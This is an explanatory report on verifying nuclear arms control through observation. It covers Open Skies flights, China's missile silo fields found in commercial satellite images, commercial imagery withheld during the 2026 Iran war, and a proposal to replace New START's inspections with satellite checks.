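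Aircraft could also fly beneath cloud that blocked the view from orbit. This required a camera with a wider view, so that pictures taken from the lower height would still be no sharper than 30 cm. Aircraft were not tied to a fixed orbit, so they could photograph several distant bases in one morning. The notice period reduced this advantage, because the host knew when they were coming. Although the treaty allowed thermal and radar sensors, members never used them in regular service, so the flights still depended on daylight.

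Drell and Stubbs wanted the aircraft to collect air samples as well as pictures. Extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas invisible to satellite cameras. Researchers had claimed to detect, from 39 km away, the extraction of a few hundred grams of plutonium a week. An aircraft could have sampled the air downwind of a suspect site, and the gas would probably have kept seeping out even if the owners stopped work when they received notice of the flight. The treaty's members could have added air-sampling equipment by consensus but did not.

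Members made 739 flights between August 2002 and December 2010, according to Drell and Stubbs, and more than 1,500 by 2019, according to The Fulcrum. They flew about 85 to 90 a year throughout, so the flights had become routine. These counts do not show whether the flights prevented any misjudgement.

### Kaliningrad, Georgia and Hawaii

American complaints about Russia mainly concerned two places, one of which was Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian region on the Baltic between Poland and Lithuania. Russia limited each flight there to 500 km, saying that longer flights disrupted civil air traffic. The limit meant that each flight could pass close to fewer bases. A 500 km flight could in principle photograph the whole region, which is only about 200 km long, because the cameras could reach 50 km to either side. But from 35,000 feet, ground 50 km to the side is almost five times as far from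 the camera as ground directly below, so a resolution of 30 cm becomes about 1.4 m, and the shallow angle makes it worse.

The other place was Russia's border with Georgia. The treaty kept aircraft at least 10 km from the border of any non-member state. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised two Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent countries, and then refused flights within 10 km of them. Almost every other government regarded both regions as part of Georgia, which was a member, so in their view the rule did not apply. Losing a strip 10 km wide mattered little militarily, but accepting Russia's reading would have implied that the two regions were states.

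In February 2016 Russia protested that Turkey had refused it a flight. Its delegation, quoted by the Russian state news agency TASS, cited the right to observe any point on a member's territory. The United States responded to Russia's limit on flights over Kaliningrad by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii.

### Did Russia gain more than the United States?

Some American officers and members of Congress objected to Russian flights over the United States even when Russia followed the rules. They feared that new digital cameras would help Russia map bases, power stations and other infrastructure. When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the American withdrawal in May 2020, he said Russia appeared to be using the pictures to plan conventional missile attacks on such targets.

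Critics also argued that satellites had made the treaty unnecessary. Companies had been selling pictures as sharp as those from the flights for several years, and the American government's own satellites were much better. This seemed to weaken the fear of Russian spying, because Russia could buy commercial pictures or use its own satellites. Critics replied that Russia had fewer good satellites, so it gained more from the exchange than the United States did. That may have been true, but so did Germany, Poland and Ukraine, for the same reason. American monitors also rode on the Russian flights and knew exactly what the cameras had recorded.

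European governments mostly agreed with Washington about the violations but disagreed about the remedy. The day after the announcement, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that Russia had for many years imposed restrictions "inconsistent with the treaty", according to The Express Tribune's *NATO allies remain committed to arms control treaty* (2020). The allies were still trying to persuade Russia to return to full compliance, and several urged the United States to stay. Leaving would not reopen Kaliningrad to American aircraft, and it would end the United States' right to fly over the rest of Russia.

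### Two withdrawals in thirteen months

President Trump explained the US withdrawal by saying "Until they adhere we will pull out", according to Shephard Media's *US pulls out of Treaty on Open Skies*. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, six months after the United States gave formal notice.

The American withdrawal created a new problem for Russia. European members could still photograph Russian territory, and Russia suspected that they would pass the pictures to the United States, which no longer had to accept Russian flights. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, demanded written guarantees that members would not give the United States data from flights over Russia, and that they would not close any part of their territory because American bases stood there.

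The treaty already reserved the data for members, but Russia wanted a binding promise that they would not share it with the United States. On 22 December 2020 it gave the other members until 1 January to accept its terms. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum but offered to continue talks in the treaty's commission. Graef's account suggests that Russia had little patience for negotiation, since it had already stopped its own flights and introduced quarantine rules that made foreign ones almost impossible. Its worry about the data was still reasonable, because few NATO governments could have convinced Moscow that they were withholding useful pictures of Russian forces from the United States.

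As a presidential candidate in May 2020, Joe Biden condemned Trump's decision to withdraw, but he did not reverse it as president. Rejoining would probably have needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. In March 2021 the State Department told allies that returning to a treaty Russia was still violating would send the "wrong message", and the Air Force prepared to retire its two observation aircraft. On 27 May the United States told Russia that it had decided not to rejoin. Russia's own withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine.

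### The treaty without its largest members

The treaty is still in force, with 32 members. But almost a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus, including more than half of Canada's, and NATO members do not fly over one another. The members could not agree on how to divide the flights for 2022, and Sweden stopped lending its aircraft to others.

Belarus has remained a member, but it had depended on Russia for aircraft and cameras. At a conference of the members, a Belarusian diplomat asked how his country could use its right to make flights "when the skies are closed to Belarus", according to the official website Belarus.by. He was referring to neighbouring countries that had closed their airspace to Belarusian aircraft.

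Much of the remaining activity is in the Balkans. In 2026 Bosnia and Herzegovina's defence ministry announced flights over the country by German, Turkish and Romanian aircraft. The Romanian flight, planned for September, was to be shared with Spain, Portugal and the Benelux countries, according to RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026). Bosnian specialists were to inspect the cameras beforehand, and Bosnian officers would fly with the crew, as Russian and American officers once did on flights over their own countries.

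## China's missile silos, 2021: commercial satellite images

China never joined the Open Skies Treaty and has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, so no foreign government had a right to inspect its missile bases or photograph them from the air. In the summer of 2021, three small groups of researchers found three fields of missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts. They used satellite images that anyone could buy from a company or download from the European Space Agency. The three fields now contain 320 silos, while the Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had about 100 intercontinental missiles.

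### How the researchers searched

The search began at Jilantai, a missile training area in Inner Mongolia, where Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists had reported new silos in 2019. Chinese crews covered the first silos there with solid buildings. The Federation's *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* describes how, by early 2021, crews were working on more silos and had begun to cover them with inflatable domes like the ones over indoor tennis courts. Researchers had a good idea of what the domes were hiding because a satellite had photographed one of the earlier silos in August 2019, before its cover went up. The image showed a deep hole 6 m wide inside a shallower one 14 to 15 m wide.

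Decker Eveleth, who was about to start a university course, had worked with Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute in California on a list of Chinese missile units. In June 2021 he found dozens of the same domes near Yumen in Gansu province. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, credit the discovery to Planet's small satellites, which photograph the region almost daily at a resolution of 3 m. A high-resolution image covers only about 30 square miles (78 square kilometres), so covering the Yumen field would have taken about 14 of them, and somebody would have needed a reason to order them.

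The domes made the search easier because the common rectangular type covers about 4,100 square metres, or roughly 460 pixels in a 3 m image, while an open hole 6 m wide would fill about three. Chinese crews had practical reasons to use them, since winter temperatures at Jilantai fall below −25 °C, which can crack fresh concrete, and sandstorms are common. The Soviet Union had complained about similar American shelters under the SALT ban on deliberate concealment, but China has not agreed to any such ban.

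Other signs supported the identification. Some images showed a circular excavation before a dome covered it. The domes stood about 3 km from their nearest neighbours. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, ran from several half-buried structures to ten domes each, which suggested that the structures were launch control centres. Lewis and Eveleth first told reporters that construction began after February 2021, but they later found work from March 2020 that they had overlooked in older images, and they published the correction. The field had therefore gone unnoticed by the public for about 15 months, though most of the construction took place in the last few.

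### Counting silos before crews had dug them

Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists found the second field near Hami, 380 km north-west of Yumen. Domes covered only 14 silos there, and crews had cleared the ground for another 19. The federation's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* nevertheless estimated a total of about 110 silos, because the outline of an almost perfect grid was already visible.

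The area of a silo field can be estimated from the spacing of its grid. If silos stand at the corners of equilateral triangles with 3 km sides, each takes up about 7.8 square kilometres (3² × √3 ÷ 2). A field of 110 silos then needs about 860 square kilometres, and one of 120 about 940. Analysts have since measured areas about a fifth larger, which leaves room for support buildings and a margin around the edge.

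Rod Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research unit, found the third field, at Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, using images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. The images resolve only about 10 m, but a dome still fills more than 40 pixels. Lee counted 29 sites, 13 of them with domes, in *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*. Chinese missile units usually have launchers in multiples of six or twelve, so he expected at least 30 to 36 silos. The eventual number was about three times as large, and the silos do not follow a neat grid.

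| Field | Who found it, and when they announced it | Estimate in summer 2021 | Count in 2026 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | Middlebury Institute, 30 June | 120 | 120 | 1,110 km² |
| Hami | Federation of American Scientists, 26 July | 110 | 110 | 1,030 km² |
| Hanggin Banner (also called Ordos or Yulin) | China Aerospace Studies Institute, 12 August | at least 30 to 36 | 90 | 830 km² |

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2026 figures, and the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* gives the dates. China is also building about 30 silos for older liquid-fuelled missiles in its central and eastern mountains, bringing the total to 350.

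The three teams worked separately and used different satellites, but all of them relied on the sites' resemblance to Jilantai. If the domes at Jilantai had covered something else, all three would have made the same mistake. Tearline's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* later used the terrain of the known fields to identify other regions where China could build new ones quickly.

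### Silos or wind turbines?

The Chinese government neither confirmed nor denied that the sites were silos. According to *Why has China doubled its nuclear capacity in the last decade?* (Feng, 2026), Chinese state media described them as wind farms until 2024. This had some plausibility, because wind turbines also stand in regular rows in the desert. The researchers found a site in Inner Mongolia with spacing much like that of the silo fields, but sharper images showed that its structures were turbines, which were much smaller and looked quite different.

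Stronger evidence appeared as crews removed the domes, more than 40 of them by November 2021. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* describes an apparent silo hatch on a raised mound at Yumen after the domes were removed, with small buildings beside it and an access road with turns wide enough for a missile truck. Near Hami, heaps of excavated soil marked tunnels into the mountains. At Jilantai, where the same features appeared, a satellite had already photographed what looked like crews loading a missile. The company Capella Space also imaged one of the Yumen domes with radar, which passes through fabric. The image showed the frame of the airlock and considerable activity in the middle of the floor, but little else.

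The federation's analysts still wrote of "suspected" silos and warned themselves against confirmation bias. Their caution was sensible, though the case was already strong. American military officials had by then appeared to confirm that the fields were part of China's nuclear programme, and the sites had hatches, which wind turbines do not need.

### Which silos hold missiles

A closed silo looks the same from above whether or not it holds a missile. Lewis leaned strongly towards the view that China would leave many of its silos empty and move a smaller number of missiles among them, so that an attacker would have to aim at every silo. Eveleth was neutral. The United States had considered such a "shell game" in the late 1970s, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles, and China reportedly studied the idea before building decoy silos instead. Kristensen and Korda (2021) doubted that a shell game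 explained the new fields, since one large field would have been enough.

In July 2021 the federation estimated that Chinese intercontinental missiles could carry about 185 warheads. That total would stay the same if the 230 new silos were left empty, rise to 415 if each held a single-warhead missile, and rise to 875 if each held a missile with three warheads. The satellite images would have looked the same in all three cases.

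The latest official American estimate dates from 23 December 2025, when the Pentagon reported that China had "likely loaded more than 100" silos in the three fields with solid-fuelled DF-31 missiles. That is roughly a third of the silos (Liang 2026, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*). The report was still the newest edition in November 2026, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. It estimated that China had 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles, so many silos were probably still empty.

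Independent analysts have not been able to confirm the estimate. Kristensen and colleagues searched several companies' satellite images, of different types, and found no widespread loading in any of the fields. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, suggests that the Pentagon may be relying on agents or intercepted signals instead. Loading a silo may take only hours, so commercial satellites could easily miss one loading, but they are less likely to miss all of them. If each of 100 loadings had even a 3 per cent chance of appearing in a commercial image, the chance of missing them all would be about 5 per cent (0.97¹⁰⁰). This assumes that the chances are independent, but crews who always worked at night or between satellite passes would avoid detection every time. The failure to see loading is therefore only weak evidence against the Pentagon's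 figure.

Analysts can also misread an image if they do not know what else has happened. In April and May 2024, camouflage structures covered more than 30 silos at Yumen. The federation's analysts concluded that crews were probably repairing or replacing silo lids. The structures were too low for loading missiles, and American intelligence had reported earlier that year that corrupt contractors had supplied lids that did not work properly. Without this information, analysts might have thought that crews were hiding missiles.

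Construction around the silos has continued. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) reports more than 80 concrete pads in the desert beyond the fields, possibly for mobile missile launchers and air-defence batteries. Beijing has not explained the construction. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), a government paper of November 2025 repeated that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires. Zhang, who works from Chinese-language sources, argues that Chinese leaders are trying to make sure that enough missiles would survive an American attack. Either full or empty silos would be consistent with that aim.

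### Warhead plants in Sichuan

Imagery analysts have also followed the factories that make the warheads. Renny Babiarz led a study of two sites in the mountains of Sichuan province for the Open Nuclear Network in Vienna and the London research centre VERTIC. China built the sites there six decades ago to protect them from American or Soviet attack.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China expands nuclear warhead manufacturing capacity, research finds* (2025) explains how analysts identify warhead plants. They look in declassified documents and academic papers for a likely location, then search satellite images for specialised structures, such as blast chambers, and compare these with known plants abroad. Analysts believe workers at Pingtong make plutonium pits, the metal cores of warheads. The main building there has a ventilation stack 110 m high and resembles a pit factory at Los Alamos in the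 United States. New fencing has more than doubled the secured area over the past five years. Zitong has domed test chambers and a tube about 600 m long for simulating blasts, which suggest work on the explosives that compress the core.

Buckley and Chang (2026), in *Deep in China's mountains, nuclear revival takes shape in remote facilities*, report Zhang's view that the images show the plants growing but not how many warheads they have made. He thinks some of the work may be for safety, or for adapting warheads to new missiles. Babiarz agrees that China may be modernising old warheads as well as adding new ones. The Pentagon judged that Chinese warhead production slowed in 2024, while the buildings were still growing, so floor space is a poor guide to output from one year to the next, though it may be a better guide to what China could produce later.

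### Pictures that anyone can buy

In April 2021, two months before Eveleth's discovery, the American admiral in charge of nuclear forces told Congress that a "breathtaking expansion" was under way in China (Anchorage Daily News, *China is building more than 100 new missile silos*, 2021). American officials had made similar claims for years without giving the public details. Once newspapers published pictures of the domes, people who distrusted the Pentagon could see them for themselves, and American officials could discuss the silos without revealing what their own satellites had seen. Carter's officials had wanted something like this in 1978, when they admitted that spy satellites existed but released no pictures.

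Accusations are harder for outsiders to judge without pictures. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring stations confirmed two small tremors near China's test site that day but could not determine their cause. The United States published no further evidence. Commercial images show new tunnels and drill rigs at the site, which are consistent with preparations for a test but do not show that one took place.

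In *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues call this kind of monitoring "public technical means", after "national technical means", the treaty phrase for spy satellites. They warn that research groups with small budgets may lack the software or training to interpret images properly, and that a mistaken claim can spread as quickly as a correct one, leaving governments to sort through competing accounts. The governments that signed an agreement still decide whether a state has broken it.

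Mistakes can also become harder to spot when estimates rely on one another. Kristensen and colleagues warn of an "echo chamber" in which official and private reports borrow each other's figures, sometimes without the reader knowing. They acknowledge that their own estimate of 620 Chinese warheads is an example. Their observations match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only if they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos, where they have not seen widespread loading. The two totals therefore do not independently confirm each other. Official secrecy does not prevent errors either. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, several times what it turned out to have.

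### How the IAEA uses satellite images

The International Atomic Energy Agency has no right to inspect Chinese warhead plants, because China is one of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. In other countries, its inspectors check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. They missed the enrichment work at Tuwaitha, in Iraq. The agency now has its own satellite imagery analysts, who help inspectors decide where to look.

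Many states have signed an additional agreement, drawn up after the Iraqi discoveries, that obliges them to give the IAEA a map of each nuclear site and a description of every building on it. Before a visit, an analyst can compare the map with a recent image. A building missing from the map, or heavy cooling equipment on the roof of a supposed warehouse, gives inspectors something specific to ask about. They can request access, usually with 24 hours' notice. Images also help the agency notice changes between visits and choose which sites to inspect, since it has far fewer inspectors than buildings.

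Commercial satellite images work best when somebody can follow up on the ground. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and the agency has since had to rely largely on images and other open sources for its reports on the country. Steam from a cooling tower is a sign that a reactor is running, but it does not show how much plutonium the operators have extracted from the fuel. UNMOVIC was in a similar position in Iraq after the invasion.

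### When a supplier stops selling

The companies that own commercial satellites need licences and customers. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how much independent analysts depended on one firm, Planet. In the first days, news organisations used satellite pictures, many from Planet, to report damage to American bases and to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people.

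*Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes what followed. On 6 March Planet delayed new images of the Gulf by four days, and on 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran. On 4 April it stopped supplying images of the region indefinitely, including those taken since about 9 March. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reported that Planet told its customers the US government had asked all imagery companies to do this voluntarily. Vantor, formerly Maxar, said that nobody had contacted it, but it was already restricting images of parts of the region under its own rules.

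American law gives the government a stronger tool, known as "shutter control". Since 1992 every American operator has needed a licence that lets the government order it to withhold images for national security. Washington has never formally used this power. A voluntary request achieved much the same result, but it left no order that anyone could challenge and avoided the rule, in force since 2020, that restrictions must cover the smallest area and shortest time necessary.

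The stated reason was to stop Iran from using the images to target American and allied forces. The danger is real, since a fresh image of an airfield shows where aircraft are parked. Sam Lair, a researcher at the centre where Eveleth had worked, thought a two-week delay already solved that problem, because aircraft move, and that the longer hold was probably due to embarrassment. An indefinite hold also withholds evidence about things that do not move, such as a ruined school or a nuclear plant.

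In July Planet restored access to its images of nearly 800 Iranian sites but kept its limits on images of most of the Middle East, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, according to *BBC* (LB.ua, 2026). In November the New York Times reported that the US was putting new pressure on companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones (cited in Abdel-Ghani, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, 2026). Analysts of Chinese silos have not lost access in this way, but they buy many of their pictures from the same companies.

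Washington had less influence over foreign suppliers. On 8 May the State Department imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms it accused of helping Iran with satellite images or analysis. According to IBTimes UK, one of them, MizarVision, owned no spy satellites. It bought commercial images, some from Western companies, used software to label aircraft, radars and fuel stores, and posted the results on social media. After the sanctions, it put the notice in a recruitment advertisement. American intelligence officials reportedly believed that Iran was using the posts to plan strikes, though CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from American suppliers. The trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between reassurance and exposure also applies to commercial images.

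### Fakes, decoys and software

After Planet's images became unavailable, Washington Post reporters used images released by Iran, which had an interest in exaggerating its success. They compared the Iranian images with the last available Planet images to check that the buildings matched, and with coarser European ones to check that the damage appeared there too. The Iranian images passed both checks. The reporters eventually counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, including ten that Iran's images had not shown.

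The method works because a forger has to match every other picture of the same place, including ones the forger has never seen. Software can now produce a convincing satellite image of a building that does not exist, but it cannot add the building to images in another company's archive. Open Skies addressed this problem by giving both sides a copy of the negative. Commercial imagery needs several suppliers that do not answer to the same government, and the restrictions of 2026 reduced the number available for the Middle East.

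A state can also build decoys rather than alter images. In the 1980s, China dug shallow holes made to look like missile silos. Watching a site for months helps expose decoys, because a real silo needs a deep excavation, wall sections, cables and regular maintenance. A decoy that imitated all of these would cost nearly as much as a real silo.

Newer deceptions target the software that sorts the images. Satellites take far more pictures than people can examine, so analysts train programs to pick out aircraft, vehicles or construction. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses attacks on such programs. Researchers have shown that a pattern painted or laid on an object can make a program miss or misidentify it, even when a person would easily recognise it. Someone who tampers with the training examples might also make the program ignore a chosen kind of object. Comparing photographs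 with radar images makes such tricks harder, because a painted pattern has little effect on radar echoes.

The risk is greatest in a wide search like Eveleth's. If a program misses a field of domes, probably nobody will look at that picture, so analysts who search this way also need to check a sample of the pictures the program rejected.

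## A proposal to replace New START's inspections with satellites

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a treaty limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Inspections had stopped almost six years earlier, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Documents in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* show why they never resumed. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to American inspectors, complaining that sanctions kept its inspectors from flying to the United States or getting transit visas. When President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he said that NATO countries wanted to defeat Russia "and also to get to our nuclear sites". Russia then stopped sharing data on its forces, and the United States soon did the same, though both said they would keep to the treaty's limits.

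In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but he let the treaty expire without accepting. He later called it a "bad deal", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). His officials argued that a treaty with Russia alone made no sense while China was building up its forces. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed to start new talks soon. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reported that by late September Putin's spokesman was complaining that they had not begun.

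On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula from 1985, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they gave no timetable and did not mention treaty talks. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals. In a possible sign of movement, Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the other two cut their arsenals deeply before it joins any talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China in December.

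### What satellites would have to check

The United States and Russia could add warheads fastest by putting them on missiles and bombers they already have. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) estimates that the United States could go from 400 to as many as 800 warheads on its land-based missiles and realistically add 400 to 500 on its submarines. The United States also stores hundreds of bombs and cruise missiles at bomber bases, where crews could load them within days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Neither country would have to build a new silo, so counting silos from orbit would not reveal the increase.

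Morić and Korda published their plan, which they call "cooperative technical means", in November 2025, three months before the treaty expired. Each country would watch the other with its own or commercial satellites, as before, and would also make its weapons easier for the other's satellites to see. The INF Treaty and START I had used such displays alongside inspectors, but under this plan they would replace inspectors. The two governments would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, agree not to interfere with each other's satellites, and set up a commission for disputes. They could do this without a formal treaty, avoiding a ratification vote in the US Senate.

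### Open doors, painted codes and bare warheads

To check whether a silo held a missile, the inspecting country would choose the silo and a time window, and the host would open the door for a passing satellite. Submarine crews in port would open the hatches over their missile tubes. Only passes almost overhead would work, because a camera looking down at 45 degrees sees only as far into a shaft as the shaft is wide.

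Commercial pictures may not be sharp enough to show whether a launcher is loaded. Morić and Korda print one, with a resolution of 30 cm, of a submarine with open hatches. It shows five bumps in the tubes, which could be missile canisters or the seals that keep water out. A government satellite with 10 cm resolution could probably tell a full silo from an empty one in good weather, unless the host had put a decoy inside. Since the agreement would limit loaded silos, the most useful decoy would be a false floor that hid a missile. The plan suggests lighting the shafts, painting missile covers in distinctive colours and putting radar reflectors in empty silos. These steps would help an honest host show what its silos hold, but a dishonest one could put a reflector on top of a false floor.

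Bombers and mobile launchers would carry painted codes. Radar satellites would count the aircraft at a base in any weather, with software sorting them by type. When the sky cleared, a sharper camera would photograph the codes, and analysts would compare them with a confidential list of where each aircraft should be. Two bombers with the same code would be evidence of cheating.

The codes would have to be large. Letters on a simple dot-matrix display are seven dots high, so if each dot must cover 30 cm, a letter must be about 2 m tall. Letters that size fit easily on a B-52's wing but are harder to fit on a missile truck about 3 m wide. For trucks, Morić and Korda suggest simpler marks for each base, which crews could remove before going out on patrol. Analysts could then count the trucks at a base, but not those hidden in the forest.

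To count warheads, the host would remove the nose cover from a missile chosen by the other side and leave the warheads uncovered while a satellite passed overhead. New START's inspectors saw only covered shapes, but Morić and Korda think covering the warheads would be unnecessary, because a camera hundreds of kilometres away could not measure a warhead or show how it was made. A modern warhead is a cone roughly half a metre wide at its base, which would be about five pixels wide at 10 cm resolution and fewer than two at 30 cm, so reliably counting a cluster of them would require the best government satellites. Russia has fewer good satellites than the United States and might gain less from the exchange.

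Satellite checks would disturb a base less than visits do, so the two sides could agree to more checks. If one missile in ten were overloaded, increasing the number of random counts from New START's ten to thirty would cut the chance of missing the cheating from about 35 per cent to about 4 per cent (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

As an alternative, the plan offers a counting rule that assigns a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. The number would be hard to choose. American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads on average but can carry eight. A rule of eight would count 800 to 900 warheads that are not on the submarines. If the rule used five, satellites could not show whether crews had added three more to a missile.

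### Catching a crew as it loads a missile

The host would have to announce each loading in advance, so satellites would be used to look for unannounced ones. Loading a heavy SS-18 takes about 12 hours by the Sandia estimate, and Morić and Korda assume that other missiles take about as long. The cranes and trucks beside the silo are easy to see during that time.

If a satellite passes once every 24 hours, a crew that starts a 12-hour job at a random time has an even chance of being at work during a pass. But orbits are predictable, and a crew that starts an hour after a pass will finish 11 hours before the next one.

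| Time between passes | Chance of catching a loading begun at random | Chance if the crew starts just after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 100% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 50% | 0% |
| 48 hours | 25% | 0% |
| 72 hours | 17% | 0% |

To be sure of catching the crew, the inspecting country needs every satellite pass to come less than 12 hours after the one before. A short average gap is not enough, because four satellites that all crossed a base between 10 a.m. and noon would leave it unwatched for the next 22 hours. Ordinary cameras cannot meet this requirement in winter, when the night at Tatishchevo, a Russian silo field, lasts about 16 hours. Morić and Korda cite simulations in which commercial satellites pass often enough, but on winter nights these would have to be radar satellites.

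Adding warheads to a missile already in its silo is harder to detect, because the host could describe the work as maintenance. The plan relies on noticing an unusual amount of "maintenance" over several months, which would suggest, but not prove, that something else was going on.

### Finding tyre tracks with radar

The plan also covers warheads in storage, which New START's inspectors could not check. Russia has an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons and the United States about 200, and no treaty has limited either stock. Under the plan, the host would declare its storage sites and agree not to move large vehicles in or out without notice. Satellites cannot watch a gate continuously, so analysts would look for signs that a truck had passed while no satellite was overhead. The method is called coherent change detection, and it uses synthetic aperture radar:

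1. A satellite sends radar pulses towards the site. For each pixel it records the strength of the echo and its phase, meaning the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives. The echo combines reflections from all the stones, ruts and blades of grass in that pixel.
2. Some days later the satellite returns to almost the same position and repeats the measurement from the same angle.
3. A computer lines up the two images and calculates how much the phase has changed in each pixel. The phase is very sensitive to distance. With a wavelength of 3 cm, a stone that moves 1 mm closer shortens the round trip by 2 mm, which shifts the phase by 24 degrees.
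4. The computer then compares neighbouring pixels. It treats each phase change as an arrow of length 1 and averages the arrows in a small patch. On undisturbed ground the arrows point nearly the same way and their average has a length close to 1. Where a truck has pushed the stones about, the arrows point in all directions and largely cancel, so the average is close to 0. This length is called the coherence.
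5. The result is a map in which undisturbed ground is white and disturbed ground is black, so a vehicle's route appears as a dark line.

The radar company ICEYE produced such a map of an electricity substation in Alberta in May 2023, and vehicle tracks are clearly visible on the compacted sand. Another of its maps shows military tracks across fields near Yelnya, in western Russia, before the invasion of Ukraine. The satellite did not have to be overhead when the vehicles passed in either case. For slow and bulky work such as loading a silo, the same method could reveal traffic that occurred between two satellite passes, even if they were too far apart to image the crew at work.

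Rain, snow and growing plants also disturb the ground, so natural surfaces give many false alarms. Snowfall could also hide a convoy's tracks. Morić and Korda suggest covering the access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, since a truck can move a heavy chain but wind cannot. Concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors would force the host to bring in heavy machinery before removing anything. Tracks still do not show what a truck was carrying, so the host would have to explain each track.

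This part of the plan would still use inspectors, who would visit places declared free of nuclear weapons to confirm that none were there before satellites took over. Morić and Korda expect governments to accept these visits more easily because the inspectors would not go near any weapons.

### What the plan would miss

Morić and Korda accept that satellites could not tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy of the same shape. Without the inspectors' radiation detectors, a count of ten cones shows only that the missile carries at most ten warheads. This matters little for enforcing a limit, because a host has little reason to claim more warheads than it has. The plan could also miss a few weapons driven out of storage, and a host might not declare every storage site. Morić and Korda argue that cheating enough to matter would require guarded bunkers, vehicles and repeated operations, which satellites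 would eventually detect.

NIPP (2023), an American research institute critical of New START, objected that satellites cannot show how many warheads are on Russian missiles or whether crews have secretly added more. The last American report on Russian compliance partly supports this objection. In it, the United States ruled out large-scale violations but judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists points out that American intelligence was good enough to raise this question without inspectors. However, it was not good enough to answer it, and it probably drew on intercepted signals and on what inspectors had learned before 2020, as well as on satellite images. What the inspectors learned will become less useful as Russia replaces its missiles.

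If the host opened doors and uncovered warheads, satellites could address this weakness more directly than without its help. This would not settle a dispute over a handful of warheads, but it would make it harder to add several hundred unnoticed.

### Parked bombers and Ukrainian drones

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked at least four Russian airfields with drones launched from trucks inside Russia, in an operation it called Spiderweb. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Podvig, interviewed in Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'* (2025), thought that several Tu-95 bombers were probably beyond repair.

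New START required a country to leave a bomber in the open only to show that it had eliminated it, though many commentators blamed the treaty for the losses. Article X banned concealment that impeded verification but explicitly exempted "environmental shelters", which Podvig confirmed included hangars. bne IntelliNews' *START missile treaty exposed Russia's nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* (2025) nevertheless reported that Russia had been obliged to keep its bombers where satellites could see them. Michael Flynn, a former American national security adviser quoted by Asianet Newsable, also said that the aircraft "HAVE to be out in full view". The mistake may come from START I, under which countries displayed bombers on request.

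Russia had left its bombers outside by choice, and the Ukrainians did not need a satellite to find them. Podvig said that "a person sitting on a hill with binoculars" could have confirmed that the aircraft were there. But painted codes would require bombers to stand outside much of the time, because a satellite can read a code only when the bomber is outdoors under a clear sky, and nobody can schedule clear skies. That is close to what critics wrongly thought New START required, and Russia now has good reason to refuse it.

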